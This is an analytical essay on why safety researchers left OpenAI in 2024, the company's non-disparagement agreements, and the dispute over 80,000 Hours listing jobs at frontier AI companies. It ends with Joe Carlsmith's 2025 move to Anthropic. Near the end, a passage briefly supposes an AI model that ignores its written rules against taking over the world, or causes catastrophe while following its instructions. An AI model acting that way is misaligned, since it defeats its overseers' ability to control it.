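Five safety staff who left in 2024 gave reasons that bear on the influence claim, and they did not all have the same complaint.

| Person | Role at OpenAI | Left in 2024 | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | Superalignment researcher | February | None at first, later lost trust |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | April | Lost trust in the leadership |
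| Jan Leike | Head of alignment | May | Resources and direction |
| Miles Brundage | Senior adviser on AGI readiness | October | Independence and freedom to publish |
| Rosie Campbell | AGI Readiness team member | End of year | No place left for her work |

OpenAI aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work. Kokotajlo writes that he quit after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he said that communications and lobbying staff had gained more say over what researchers could publish, with a "chilling effect" on work about the risks of AGI.

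Kokotajlo also described a plan from 2022 that relied on drafting policy, a slower way to have influence. OpenAI and other companies would adopt safety frameworks voluntarily, and governments would use these as a template for laws. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models. Kokotajlo called this opposition a kind of betrayal of the plan. If he is right, safety staff can help write a company's commitments without having any say in whether the company supports making them law.

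Kokotajlo still felt he had learned a lot and had "probably made a positive difference", and he regretted only that he hadn't left sooner. He named no decision that he had changed, so the difference may have come from his research. He also acknowledged that he had not seen what happened behind the scenes after the board crisis, so his view of the leadership's motives is weaker evidence than his experience of publishing.

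Saunders announced his departure in February without explaining it, and answered "no comment" when asked why. By August he was criticising OpenAI openly. He and Kokotajlo wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047 that the company's complaints about the bill did not seem to be in good faith, and that they had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop its systems safely, honestly and responsibly.

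Brundage's case gives more support to the claim that safety staff can influence company decisions. His job was to advise OpenAI's executives and board on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI. When he left, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready, and that the world wasn't either. By his account, he had already told the executives and board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do, which was part of why he left. He expected to be more effective outside, where he could be independent and publish more freely. His post did not show how much of his advice OpenAI took, and the company disbanded the AGI Readiness team when he left.

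Campbell, who worked on that team, testified about its closure in Elon Musk's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said the company had become less focused on research and more on products. OpenAI let members of the team look for other jobs inside the company, but she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do. She said it would be hard for OpenAI to achieve its mission without that work. Her complaint was about direct safety work at least as much as influence, because OpenAI had closed the team where she did that work.

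Other departures fit this pattern less well. John Schulman, a co-founder who took over alignment work after Leike, left for Anthropic in August. He said he wanted to focus on alignment and hands-on research, and denied that he was leaving because OpenAI's leaders failed to support alignment. Cullen O'Keefe, who worked on policy and law, became research director of a legal institute. In April, OpenAI fired two Superalignment researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner later said he had got into trouble for sharing a memo about weak security with the board. OpenAI denied firing him for raising security concerns.

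### How many left, and who stayed

In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained, which would mean nearly half had left. He was estimating four months after his own departure, and Goldman's article does not list these people or define who counted. Reasonable counts could differ because OpenAI also employed staff who worked on the safety of its current products.

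The estimate is still plausible, because Goldman and Zvi together name 15 people who had left, and Superalignment alone had about 20 to 25 members. But the 14 may not all have resigned in protest. If they include the two researchers whom OpenAI fired, 12 of the 30 (40%) left by choice, and some of those, including Schulman, had other reasons. Kokotajlo said he could not speak to everyone's reasons, but he suspected that many shared his worries. He described the departures as uncoordinated, with "people sort of individually giving up".

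OpenAI was also losing people who did not work on safety. The head of its nonprofit work and its vice president for people left that spring. In September, Murati and McGrew, who had taken part in refusing Superalignment's requests for compute, announced that they were leaving too. Without turnover figures for the rest of the company, it's impossible to say how far the losses among safety staff exceeded the normal rate, though 40% in well under a year is high by most standards.

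About half the group stayed. Kokotajlo had friends among them, and said that some former Superalignment researchers had moved to teams where OpenAI let them continue similar projects after their leaders left. He was more worried about their judgement. He said that what people at a company think is reasonable depends on the majority view and on their incentives, so employees naturally conclude that it would be good for humanity if their own company won the race.

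### The non-disparagement agreements

Until May 2024, outsiders knew little about why former OpenAI employees rarely spoke out. That month, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed the company's non-disparagement agreements, which banned them for life from criticizing OpenAI, even on the basis of public information.

OpenAI enforced the ban on criticism through equity. The company paid employees partly in profit participation units, which work somewhat like shares, and for many people these were worth more than their salary. The paperwork they signed on joining said that anyone who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose all their units, including those they had already earned. Lawyers normally use that term for a promise not to sue over past events, and nobody Piper spoke to had given the line much thought. When they left, they found that the release also contained the ban.

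OpenAI still had leverage over former employees after they signed. They could sell their units only at events the company organised, and it could exclude them. Someone who signed might therefore stay quiet for years in the hope of selling.

Kokotajlo refused to sign. By Zvi's account, he gave up equity worth 85% of his family's net worth, though he still had a separate duty of confidentiality. His refusal is strong evidence that he believed what he said. It also shows how much money a person might have to risk to criticise OpenAI, and few people could afford to risk that much.

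Altman responded within a day or so of Piper's report. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that he had not known about the provision, and that it embarrassed him. He also said the company had already been fixing its exit paperwork for about a month. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a forum post that tracked these events, objected that the issue was whether OpenAI had threatened to take the equity, not whether it had taken any. This is a good objection, because OpenAI would have no need to take equity from people who complied with such a threat. Later that month OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, and released most of them from the ban.

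This is probably the clearest case in 2024 of safety staff helping to change a decision by OpenAI. They did so after leaving, by dissenting publicly and with a journalist's help. Altman said a fix was under way, so it is uncertain how much they contributed, but the company had not released former employees before the story came out. The affair also contributed to calls for 80,000 Hours to stop listing OpenAI jobs.

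### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public about AI. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. They argued that without proper government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold these companies to account. They said whistleblower laws were not enough because these mostly cover illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

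They asked companies to commit to four things:

- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no financial retaliation for it
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- a culture in which staff can discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against employees who reveal confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

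The signatories wanted to make it safer for employees to try to persuade their company and to dissent publicly, so that the company would at least have to hear objections and might have to answer them in public. None of this would give employees a formal say in company decisions. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

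All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, as did two of the seven former employees. OpenAI had withdrawn the non-disparagement agreements by then, so even without those agreements, critics were often unwilling to attach their names to what they said.

### What departures and silence prove

People often treat a quiet departure as a sign that the person was reasonably content. How far that is justified depends on how often discontented and contented leavers each speak out. Suppose that leavers who had little influence are unhappy and criticise the company in public 60% of the time, while those who had real influence are satisfied and do so 20% of the time. The odds that a silent leaver had little influence are then

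$$\text{odds after silence} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1-0.6}{1-0.2} = \text{odds before} \times 0.5$$

Silence halves the odds. But if an agreement like OpenAI's cuts the two rates of speaking out to 5% and 2%, silence multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97, which makes it almost worthless as evidence. These rates are all invented, but the same is true whenever a contract keeps nearly everyone quiet.

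| | Odds before | After silence | After public criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leavers free to speak | 1 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Leavers under an agreement | 1 to 1 | 0.97 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |

Public criticism is informative whether or not the person leaving is under an agreement. The agreements therefore weakened the evidence that might have favoured OpenAI more than the evidence against it. If five people who were free to speak all kept quiet, and each decided independently, the odds of poor influence would fall to 1/32 of their previous value. If all five were under an agreement, their silence would lower the odds by only about 14%. A defender of OpenAI could not rely on the silence of people who had left, because the company had given them a strong reason not to complain.

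Friendly farewells are not much more reliable as evidence. Sutskever wrote in May 2024 that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial" under Altman and his colleagues. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he later testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had spent about a year before the board crisis collecting evidence that Altman had shown a "consistent pattern of lying". He may have changed his mind before he left, but his farewell did not reveal how deeply he had distrusted Altman. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026), though the case concerned the company's charitable mission, not its safety staff's influence.

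The calculation also assumes that unhappy people are the ones without influence, which is often wrong. Leike had enough standing to co-lead a team that was publicly promised a fifth of the company's compute, and he was still unhappy about the company's priorities. Someone doing good interpretability research might be content without ever affecting a decision. A resignation is better evidence that a person disagreed with the company than that they had failed to change it. Accounts of specific decisions, such as the refused compute requests, are better evidence of how much influence staff had than general statements of disappointment or trust.

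Selection can also bias the accounts of both leavers and stayers. In a hypothetical group of 30 safety staff, 15 have a real say in decisions and 15 don't. Twelve of those without a say leave, along with 2 of those with one, giving 14 leavers and 16 stayers, the same split as in Kokotajlo's estimate. Even if everyone answers honestly, a journalist who interviews only the leavers will find that 14% had a say, while a job applicant who talks only to current staff will find that 81% do. The true figure for the whole group is 50%.

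Staff who left may also differ from their colleagues in ways unrelated to influence. Gizmodo noticed that Leike, Saunders, Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and O'Keefe were all missing from a copy of the November 2023 letter backing Altman that had 702 signatures. That copy wasn't the final version, so some of them could have signed later. But if they were among the small minority who did not support him, they may have had less influence afterwards than safety staff who did, or they may have been more willing to leave. Their experience would then be a poor guide to what a new hire with no part in that dispute could expect.

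Some of those who stay have more influence than those who left had, which is a good reason to stay. Others have more unsold equity, fewer savings or less concern about the risks. An employee whose views have moved closer to management's will disagree with fewer decisions, and may feel more influential because the company does what they want more often. In the earlier estimate, this lowers *c*, the share of decisions that safety staff contest, and so reduces their real influence even as they become more satisfied.

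## 2024 to 2026: the dispute over listing OpenAI jobs at 80,000 Hours

People were complaining about 80,000 Hours' job board before OpenAI's safety staff began to leave in 2024. In May 2023, a forum user called Remmelt emailed 80,000 Hours about jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic that it had filed under AI safety. He published the email nine months later in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (Remmelt, 2024). The OpenAI jobs included an IT engineer to look after the company's Macs, local network and audio-visual equipment, and a software engineer to build and deploy products. The Anthropic jobs included a product manager to prototype services for users, and a "prompt engineer and librarian" to find out which instructions to the model worked best for customers. 80,000 Hours told users that it had handpicked its listings to help them tackle the world's most pressing problems.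 Remmelt guessed that at least half of these users knew little about either company's history, and he wanted the listings to warn them.

80,000 Hours removed one of the jobs Remmelt had flagged, for a software engineer on a "human data" team. It said the advert looked more focused on AI capabilities than the version it had originally received. Remmelt later wrote that 80,000 Hours removed one more listing after he went public. Benjamin Hilton defended the others as good sources of career capital.

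### Raemon's case for removing OpenAI

After the resignations of spring 2024, critics began to question the safety jobs too. On 3 July, Raemon (2024), who helps run the forum LessWrong, posted *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He called on 80,000 Hours and similar organisations to stop advertising any roles at OpenAI. 80,000 Hours is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Raemon cited the compute OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team, the non-disparagement agreements, Toner's account of Altman's dealings with the board, and former employees' doubts about the company's safety culture.

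Raemon concluded that people inside OpenAI could do little to improve it. Two waves of alignment researchers had left. Several people in the second wave had said openly that they no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. The first wave had said much less, but he gave this little weight because he guessed that most of them had signed agreements not to criticise OpenAI. He thought it made no sense to keep trying to improve OpenAI's plans from inside until the company had a credible plan for preventing a catastrophe and had backed it with action.

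Raemon still thought a few people might do good there. They would need to get on with OpenAI's leaders without adopting their views, and to distinguish research that helps with long-term safety from research that mostly improves the next product. In the comments, he estimated that about one person in 200 in the effective altruism community would meet that standard. He expected people that capable to know former OpenAI employees already and not to need a job advert.

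This explains why he objected to the listings but not to 80,000 Hours' career review, although he disagreed with the review too. An article can set out the reasons for and against a job and help readers decide whether they are one of the exceptions. A listing gives a short description and a link to the employer, and it reaches many people who know little about the company. If Raemon was right about how rare the necessary skills are, the job board was mostly recruiting people who lacked them.

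Raemon did not expect a boycott to put pressure on OpenAI. When a commenter, Ben Millwood, asked how much leverage the community had, Raemon agreed that it had basically no bargaining power and that OpenAI probably didn't care about the relationship. He was mainly concerned about what the listings led readers to believe. He wanted to leave OpenAI a way back to good standing, but only through difficult steps, such as Altman leaving or senior leaders holding him to account. A new safety team would not have persuaded Raemon, because he expected OpenAI to do the minimum needed to look good.

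### A defence that does not need influence

Conor Barnes, who runs the job board, answered within two hours. He agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and said he had lost confidence that it would prioritise preventing a catastrophe. But he said 80,000 Hours did not consider a listing an endorsement of the employer. It listed roles in which people could work on important problems or build career capital, sometimes at organisations whose mission he disagreed with. In the month or so since the news about OpenAI broke, 80,000 Hours had also cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety roles, a small share of the jobs OpenAI advertised.

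Barnes then defended each kind of role. Even if OpenAI were reckless, he said, the world would be better off if its models did not leak, so people who kept them secure would be doing good. He also thought talented people should do safety research there, even if 80,000 Hours expected them to "lack political power" and their work to get lower priority than capabilities work.

Barnes's defence rests on direct safety work, with career capital as a further reason for listing some roles. It does not rely on the influence claim, and would stand even if *w* in the arithmetic of one hire were zero, meaning that safety staff lost every argument they had with management. Raemon's evidence that insiders could not change OpenAI therefore weakened the case for these listings less than it first seems. To refute Barnes, he also had to show that the work itself was of little use or did harm.

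A commenter called Rebecca pointed out that someone hired for a research job might not be able to do even the basics if the company withheld the compute it had promised. She added that it would be hard to build career capital as a researcher in a job that mainly taught people how to form alliances. This is a serious problem for Barnes's argument because researchers need resources, and someone has to win them from management. The Superalignment team had the political weakness that Barnes was prepared to accept, and this left it short of compute for its more ambitious research. His argument works better for security staff. They also need budgets and cooperation, but even a reckless company has commercial reasons to stop competitors from stealing its models. Raemon called the case for security jobs somewhat plausible and soon stopped contesting it.

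The commenter JackM defended the influence claim more directly. He argued that changing OpenAI from within was very hard but "could mean everything" if it worked, so it probably still had a higher expected value than working elsewhere. He also thought OpenAI would otherwise fill the jobs with people who cared less about safety. He could be right about expected value, but only if the chance of changing OpenAI is large enough to outweigh the harm the job might do, and he estimated neither. Raemon expected the average hire to do slightly more harm than good because, he said, OpenAI was good at finding competent people and moving them into work on capabilities.

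A commenter on Remmelt's earlier complaint had defended even a "ceremonial" safety job, one with no power to stop anything. The commenter argued that such an employee could learn what the company is doing, talk to capabilities researchers over lunch, leave a paper trail or blow the whistle, and already be in place if internal politics change. All of these are possible, but most would help only in particular circumstances. Remmelt replied that the main question for him was whether anyone would actually blow the whistle. The argument also applies better to someone who joins with a plan than to someone who takes the job because a trusted adviser listed it.

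### Whether to trust a team's description of itself

If 80,000 Hours justifies a listing by the direct safety work involved, it has to be able to recognise that work. Raemon asked how to tell a useful safety job from a fake one, using an OpenAI advert for an alignment researcher as his example. He estimated a 60% chance that it was really a capabilities job with token references to alignment.

Barnes replied that 80,000 Hours already left out some OpenAI jobs because it wasn't confident that they were about safety. He was increasingly judging roles by their team, and he went through three of them:

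- Alignment Science worked on getting AI systems to follow human intentions reliably as they outgrew direct human supervision. Barnes was excited for people to join.
- Preparedness tracked catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. He still thought it was good for people to work there.
- Safety Systems mixed problems he wanted people to work on with others closer to ordinary product work, so he thought 80,000 Hours might need to be more selective.

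He relied heavily on OpenAI's own descriptions for all three. He recognised that the teams might be short of resources, but he did not expect the descriptions to be "straightforward lies".

Raemon thought this was far too trusting, because OpenAI had already broken its promise on compute. He also cited its decision to lift restrictions on military use. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and is a harsh critic of OpenAI, objected that the company had never promised not to work with armed forces and had only let more customers use its product. Raemon conceded that this sounded plausible and edited his comment. That left the compute promise as his main evidence that OpenAI's written statements about its safety teams were unreliable. It was relevant because a description of a team is also a statement about what the company will let its staff do.

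Raemon's better argument applied even if nobody was lying. A team might study current models because this teaches it how to control much more powerful ones, it might sincerely but wrongly believe this, or it might call product work "alignment" because that sounds good. The team could describe its work the same way in each case, and an outsider would find it very hard to tell which was true. Raemon concluded that 80,000 Hours had a duty to judge for itself whether the work was worth doing.

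Barnes said he would consider dropping a team's roles if the team published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if OpenAI rewrote its stated goal to give safety less weight. For Alignment Science, he would also be concerned if the published research did not match the description.

Barnes's public commitment was useful, but the Superalignment team's history shows how little these tests would have caught. The team published relevant research within months and kept its demanding goal, so it would have passed both general tests until OpenAI dissolved it, even though managers were refusing its requests for compute. A good team can also fail a test based on publications, because security staff and people who model how someone might misuse a system often have sound reasons to publish little.

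A better test would have been to ask people who had recently left a team what they worked on and whether they got the resources they requested. This became easier after OpenAI released most former staff from their non-disparagement agreements.

### Who needs the listing

A commenter called Elizabeth asked why, even if some people could do valuable safety work at OpenAI, they would need 80,000 Hours to tell them about the jobs. OpenAI was the best-known AI company in the world, and she took it as a bad sign if a would-be safety researcher had learned of its jobs only from a job board. She thought the listing might persuade someone who was undecided, but mainly because 80,000 Hours' reputation would make the job look better. She also doubted that a disclaimer could fix this, because readers might conclude that 80,000 Hours would list such a dangerous employer only if the job was exceptionally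 good.

Her question separates the value of the job from the value of advertising it. Suppose that 40 users apply for an OpenAI safety job after seeing the listing, that 35 of them would have applied anyway, and that OpenAI hires one applicant in 50. The listing then accounts for five applications and a tenth of a hire. If an ordinary hire changes 0.025 decisions a year, as in the earlier illustration, the listing changes 0.0025 a year, or one decision every 400 years. These figures are invented, but they show how weak an argument for listings based on influence would be.

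Security jobs may be different. Elizabeth left them out of her question because a security specialist might never have thought of applying to OpenAI. If 25 of the 40 applicants would not have applied without the listing, the same calculation gives half a hire, and a security hire's work is useful even without influence over management.

Jeff Kaufman defended the general practice of listing good jobs at bad employers but largely accepted her point about safety roles. He wrote that he was not convinced that seeing these roles on the job board would improve anyone's plans. He saw little value in listing them, but also little harm.

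He and Elizabeth disagreed more about OpenAI as an employer. She thought a job board should not host a company that had threatened to take away pay its staff had already earned. Kaufman replied that bad treatment of staff is separate from whether the work does good, and that an important government job might be worth taking even if it paid very badly. Elizabeth answered that applicants know about low pay in advance, whereas OpenAI had misled people about material facts, so applicants could not trust it to keep any deal. Her answer also applies to influence, because a safety researcher who takes a job in return for promises about compute or the freedom to publish gains little from them if the company breaks them.

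### Endorsement, warnings and ratings

Barnes's statement that a listing was not an endorsement convinced few of his critics. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher active in effective altruism, thought many readers would see a listing as an endorsement despite any disclaimer, because 80,000 Hours was known for helping people to have a positive impact. He proposed splitting the job board in two. The first part would contain only roles at organisations that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse, where a new employee could do good simply by helping the organisation succeed. The second, perhaps under a different name, would contain all other roles that might do good.

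Cotton-Barratt's proposal reflects a real difference between the jobs. Employees who share an organisation's aims can support its management in good faith, but by Barnes's own account, a safety researcher at OpenAI might have to do useful work for a company whose priorities were wrong. People who expect the first kind of job may be slow to notice that they have the second. Cotton-Barratt said he would think better of the existing approach if a survey found that fewer than 10% of users saw a listing as an endorsement. Nobody in the discussion produced such a survey, so both sides were guessing how users saw the listings.

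Habryka liked the idea of separate sections but wanted 80,000 Hours to be much blunter about each employer. He compared the organization to a rating agency, which fails at its main task if it cannot give bad ratings. Many people had trusted what effective altruists said about Sam Bankman-Fried and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, and Habryka thought this had caused enormous harm. He drafted a notice that compared taking a job at OpenAI to working for a large tobacco company in the hope of making its products less harmful. The notice advised against all OpenAI roles outside safety and computer security.

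Cotton-Barratt largely agreed with the comparison to a rating agency but preferred a more courteous tone. He argued that if 80,000 Hours told people to treat OpenAI as a hostile place, the company might reasonably treat 80,000 Hours and anyone it sent as hostile too. New safety staff could then lose some of the trust they need to persuade anyone. Habryka thought 80,000 Hours should give its honest opinion and accept the consequences, and that softening a warning to avoid retaliation would mean giving in to a threat. Habryka had the better argument for the job board, because Barnes had not cited influence in defending the roles. Protecting the goodwill that influence depends on was therefore a weak reason to tell applicants less.

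Ratings also need to be independent, which is harder for 80,000 Hours with Anthropic than with OpenAI because a co-founder of its main funder is married to Anthropic's president. In July 2024 Remmelt counted 33 Anthropic jobs on the job board and complained that 80,000 Hours had been slow to act even on OpenAI. Raemon thought it should not advertise Anthropic jobs either, but considered the case less clear.

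The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wanted to go further than any of them. He argued that effective altruists had spent a decade trying and failing to influence AI companies from the inside, and that they should now stigmatise the whole industry. He thought good jobs at these companies were part of the problem, because advertising them makes the industry look respectable. He offered no evidence that stigma would slow the companies down. But he did identify a drawback that Barnes's defence of individual roles leaves out, which is that a listing can affect how people see OpenAI even if nobody applies.

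### The changes of 2024

80,000 Hours changed its notice about OpenAI several times, each time making it more critical. Barnes reported the first two changes in the discussion under Raemon's post, and the wording from March 2026 comes from 80,000 Hours' page for OpenAI.

| Date | What 80,000 Hours told job seekers about OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Early July 2024 | OpenAI is in the news over its safety work |
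| 5 July 2024 | We recommend specific positions there, and not necessarily others |
| 8 August 2024 | We post specific opportunities there; see "concerns about doing harm" and about HR practices |
| March 2026 | We "do not recommend almost any roles" there |

Raemon called the July notice pretty insufficient, but an improvement. The August notice replaced "recommend" with "post", which fits better with the claim that listings are not endorsements. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, 80,000 Hours also replaced "considerations" about working there with "concerns about doing harm". Barnes credited these improvements to the discussion and to conversations inside 80,000 Hours.

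He kept the notice short so that people would read it, but in late July Linda Linsefors wrote that she couldn't see any disclaimer. Neel Nanda, who leads a safety research team at Google DeepMind, welcomed the August wording but questioned 80,000 Hours' choice to link to a newspaper article about clauses that stopped staff from talking to regulators. He would sooner have warned a friend about the threats to equity that staff had already earned, which was a more direct risk to someone considering a job.

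80,000 Hours also rewrote its career review that August. It had decided to do so in May, before Raemon's post, because the events of the previous year had made it more worried about people working for these companies. It also wanted to explain why some people should still work there. In the new version, 80,000 Hours dropped influence from the listed advantages, advised that it "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join, and put the risk of contributing to dangerous AI first among the drawbacks. Peter Barnett had asked for that last change in the July discussion. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had pointed out that the risk was already second, and thought critics should argue with 80,000 Hours about the merits of the jobs instead of applying political pressure.

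80,000 Hours still thought an employee could act as part of an organisation's conscience, especially at a small company, but it expected that internal complaints, whistleblowing and resignations often wouldn't make a difference and might backfire. The review now matched what Barnes had written in July.

In the review, 80,000 Hours based its case for safety jobs on what people could do in them. Researchers inside a frontier AI company may have stronger models, more compute and better collaborators than they would elsewhere. 80,000 Hours recommended four kinds of role: technical safety research, some governance research and advocacy, information security, and designing and carrying out policies for releasing models safely. It thought the vast majority of other jobs at these companies were likely to speed up the development of AI that could transform the world, and that this was a big reason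 not to take them.

The advice to treat influence as a bonus doesn't quite fit the release-policy jobs, because the direct work in them is largely to influence the company. 80,000 Hours might answer that people in these jobs have a formal task and better access than a researcher who only hopes to be heard. That distinction is fair, but an applicant for a policy job still needs to find out whether management follows its policies.

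### The argument returns in 2025

In 2025 80,000 Hours moved its main effort to AGI and launched a YouTube channel, which brought a much larger audience to the same job board. In the forum discussion of *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* (2025), an academic who had co-written a report with OpenAI researchers reported following the links from the channel's first long video and finding that three of the top five jobs on the board were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The career review was much harder to find. Another commenter put the video's views at 800,000. If 1% of those viewers considered changing career, as the academic supposed, 8,000 people might follow the same links.

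The academic thought 80,000 Hours' strategy of placing people in important positions to influence those around them had repeatedly failed against chief executives who were very skilled at using power. The academic also thought safety-minded researchers had made OpenAI look more trustworthy than it was. While some of them publicly backed better protection for whistleblowers, OpenAI's leaders were putting clauses that penalised criticism into contracts. The academic did not rule out doing good inside these companies, but thought it took skill and experience that young applicants were unlikely to have. The academic suggested that 80,000 Hours flag the jobs, put them in a separate category, send readers through the career review first, or ask them to complete a short survey, as some investment firms do before selling a risky product.

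Miller complained in the same discussion that 80,000 Hours was still listing dozens of jobs at AI companies, including some in capabilities and lobbying. Barnes replied that 80,000 Hours' policy was not to post capabilities roles at frontier AI companies, and asked for examples to check. That policy was a change from Hilton's position in February 2024.

Another commenter, Jason, raised the problem of jobs that do harm no matter who holds them. If someone thinks prisons are deplorable, he wrote, it would be dishonest to advertise a prison guard's job as a way to improve society, even if a kinder guard would do less damage. Barnes agreed and said 80,000 Hours would not post a harmful role in the hope that a better person would do less harm in it, which he called "too morally fraught to propose to a stranger". It also would not post a job that someone had to do badly in order to do good. He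 could imagine listing a job in which the average hire would do harm but a user of the job board would do good, though he couldn't think of an example.

Barnes's policy requires that a job be worth doing well. This excludes one popular version of the influence claim, in which a person takes a harmful job to slow the company down or moderate what it does.

### The job board in 2026

80,000 Hours narrowed its job board further towards AI in July 2026. *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* announced that the board would stop posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. The board's manager explained that AI had progressed faster that year than he had expected, and that he thought it quite plausible that AI would transform the world within five years. 80,000 Hours kept entry-level jobs in the three areas, mainly for the skills people would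 gain from them, and did not change its listings in biosecurity, nuclear security and a few other fields.

The change probably affected users less than it might seem, because about 88% of those who had used the job board since the 2025 shift had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to transformative AI. Another 8% had clicked only or mostly on other jobs. The manager admitted that the judgement could be wrong and directed people who wanted other kinds of work to three other job boards.

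The announcement did not change the policy on OpenAI or Anthropic, but it makes the 2024 defence of those listings easier to assess. 80,000 Hours described dropping the senior health and animal welfare jobs as ceasing to recommend them, and said that a minimum standard made clear to users which options it considered best. So it treats a listing as a recommendation of the job, even if not of the employer. 80,000 Hours was also willing to drop whole categories of work despite disappointing organisations it had supported for years. Its decision to keep listing safety jobs at frontier AI companies therefore looks like a considered judgement that they are among the best available, and it is reasonable to ask for evidence of what people achieve in them.

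In March 2026 80,000 Hours listed 30 jobs at OpenAI, all in safety, policy or security. It told users that it had concerns about the company's record on safety and responsible development. It also said that OpenAI might build AGI within the next decade, in which case safety and security work there could be extremely important. It encouraged anyone with an offer to ask its advisers for help. This is a shorter version of Barnes's July 2024 argument with a much stronger warning. 80,000 Hours did not mention changing OpenAI's decisions as a reason to apply.

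The warning about Anthropic is harsher still. On an undated page listing 38 safety, policy and security jobs, 80,000 Hours' *Anthropic* says the frontier AI companies are racing towards AI that improves itself and calls this "gambling with our future". It tells readers to take a safety job at one of them only if they have a confident case for its effect on safety, compared with their other options, and have tested that case on other people. Anthropic has close personal ties to 80,000 Hours' main funder, so such blunt criticism is some evidence that those ties have not softened 80,000 Hours' public advice. This advice also brings 80,000 Hours closer to Raemon, who had wanted people to approach these jobs with a specific plan, but 80,000 Hours still publishes the listings and leaves readers to decide whether their plan is good enough.

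80,000 Hours treated Google DeepMind more gently, at least in October 2025. Its *Google DeepMind* listed three jobs and simply referred readers to the career review for the pros and cons of working there.

A warning on one site may also fail to reach people who find the same job elsewhere. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, which takes most of its listings from 80,000 Hours and another careers organisation, Probably Good, has advertised a $325,000 job in OpenAI's Preparedness team, modelling how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. The board lists the job's route to impact as "direct high impact on an important cause", a stronger recommendation than 80,000 Hours now gives in its notice about OpenAI.

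## 2025: a narrower case for taking the job, and its critics

In August 2024, 80,000 Hours removed influence from its list of reasons to join a frontier AI company. People who defended these jobs in 2025 also promised less. One of the fullest defences was *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). Carlsmith, a philosopher who had studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy since 2019, explained why he was joining a company that he thought had a serious chance of playing an important part in humanity's extinction or loss of power.

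### One task at one company

Anthropic wanted Carlsmith's help with the document that describes how Claude should think and behave, known as a constitution or model spec. He thought designing an AI's character was an unprecedented problem, that it would matter more as AI gained influence, and that his background suited him to it. He did not claim the job would let him affect when Anthropic releases a model or how much it spends on safety. He wasn't confident that Anthropic was the best place for him, but thought it plausible enough to be worth finding out.

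Helping to write this document gives him influence, but over a decision that management has asked him to help make. In terms of the earlier estimate, management will almost certainly hear him out, and he may have few arguments to win. The value of his job therefore depends mainly on *m*, his own contribution, and on whether the document is better than it would have been if the next candidate had taken the job.

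Carlsmith himself raised a serious objection to this kind of work. The greatest danger may come from an AI that ignores its instructions, and better instructions would do little to prevent that. Writing a rule against taking over the world is much easier than building a model that obeys it. He gave this objection some weight, but thought a model could also cause a catastrophe while following its instructions, as King Midas suffered by getting exactly what he asked for. He thought much of a model's behaviour might fall between obedience and disobedience. The document could also affect other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power. These are good reasons for someone with the right skills to try, but they are little evidence of what a typical hire on another team could achieve.

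Carlsmith also wanted to learn, which is a career capital argument for taking the job. He had written about frontier AI development from a distance for years and was finishing a series of essays on how to solve the alignment problem. Working at Anthropic would show him what his ideas missed, and he expected to learn a great deal even if he didn't stay. A reader, Tobias Häberli, hoped that Carlsmith would also help outsiders decide how far to trust Anthropic, but that depends on how freely Carlsmith can write about what he sees.

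### Whether the company has to do good

Much of Carlsmith's essay deals with objections that apply to anyone considering a safety job. The most basic is that Anthropic does more harm than good by intensifying the race to build dangerous AI, and that people shouldn't work for such a company.

Carlsmith thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked. A frontier AI company can study its own models and publish alarming results, set an example for the industry or argue for regulation, and he judged Anthropic unusually likely to do these things. He felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. He acknowledged that this comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would do instead. If its safety researchers would otherwise have strengthened governments, nonprofits and rival companies, a world without Anthropic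 might be better than he imagined.

In a footnote, he added that he was wary of arguments that relied on Anthropic doing good in ways that would significantly hurt its commercial success, especially if they would cripple it. Abandoning a leading model would do that kind of damage, while publishing alignment research usually doesn't. His case for the company therefore rests mainly on what it can do while remaining competitive.

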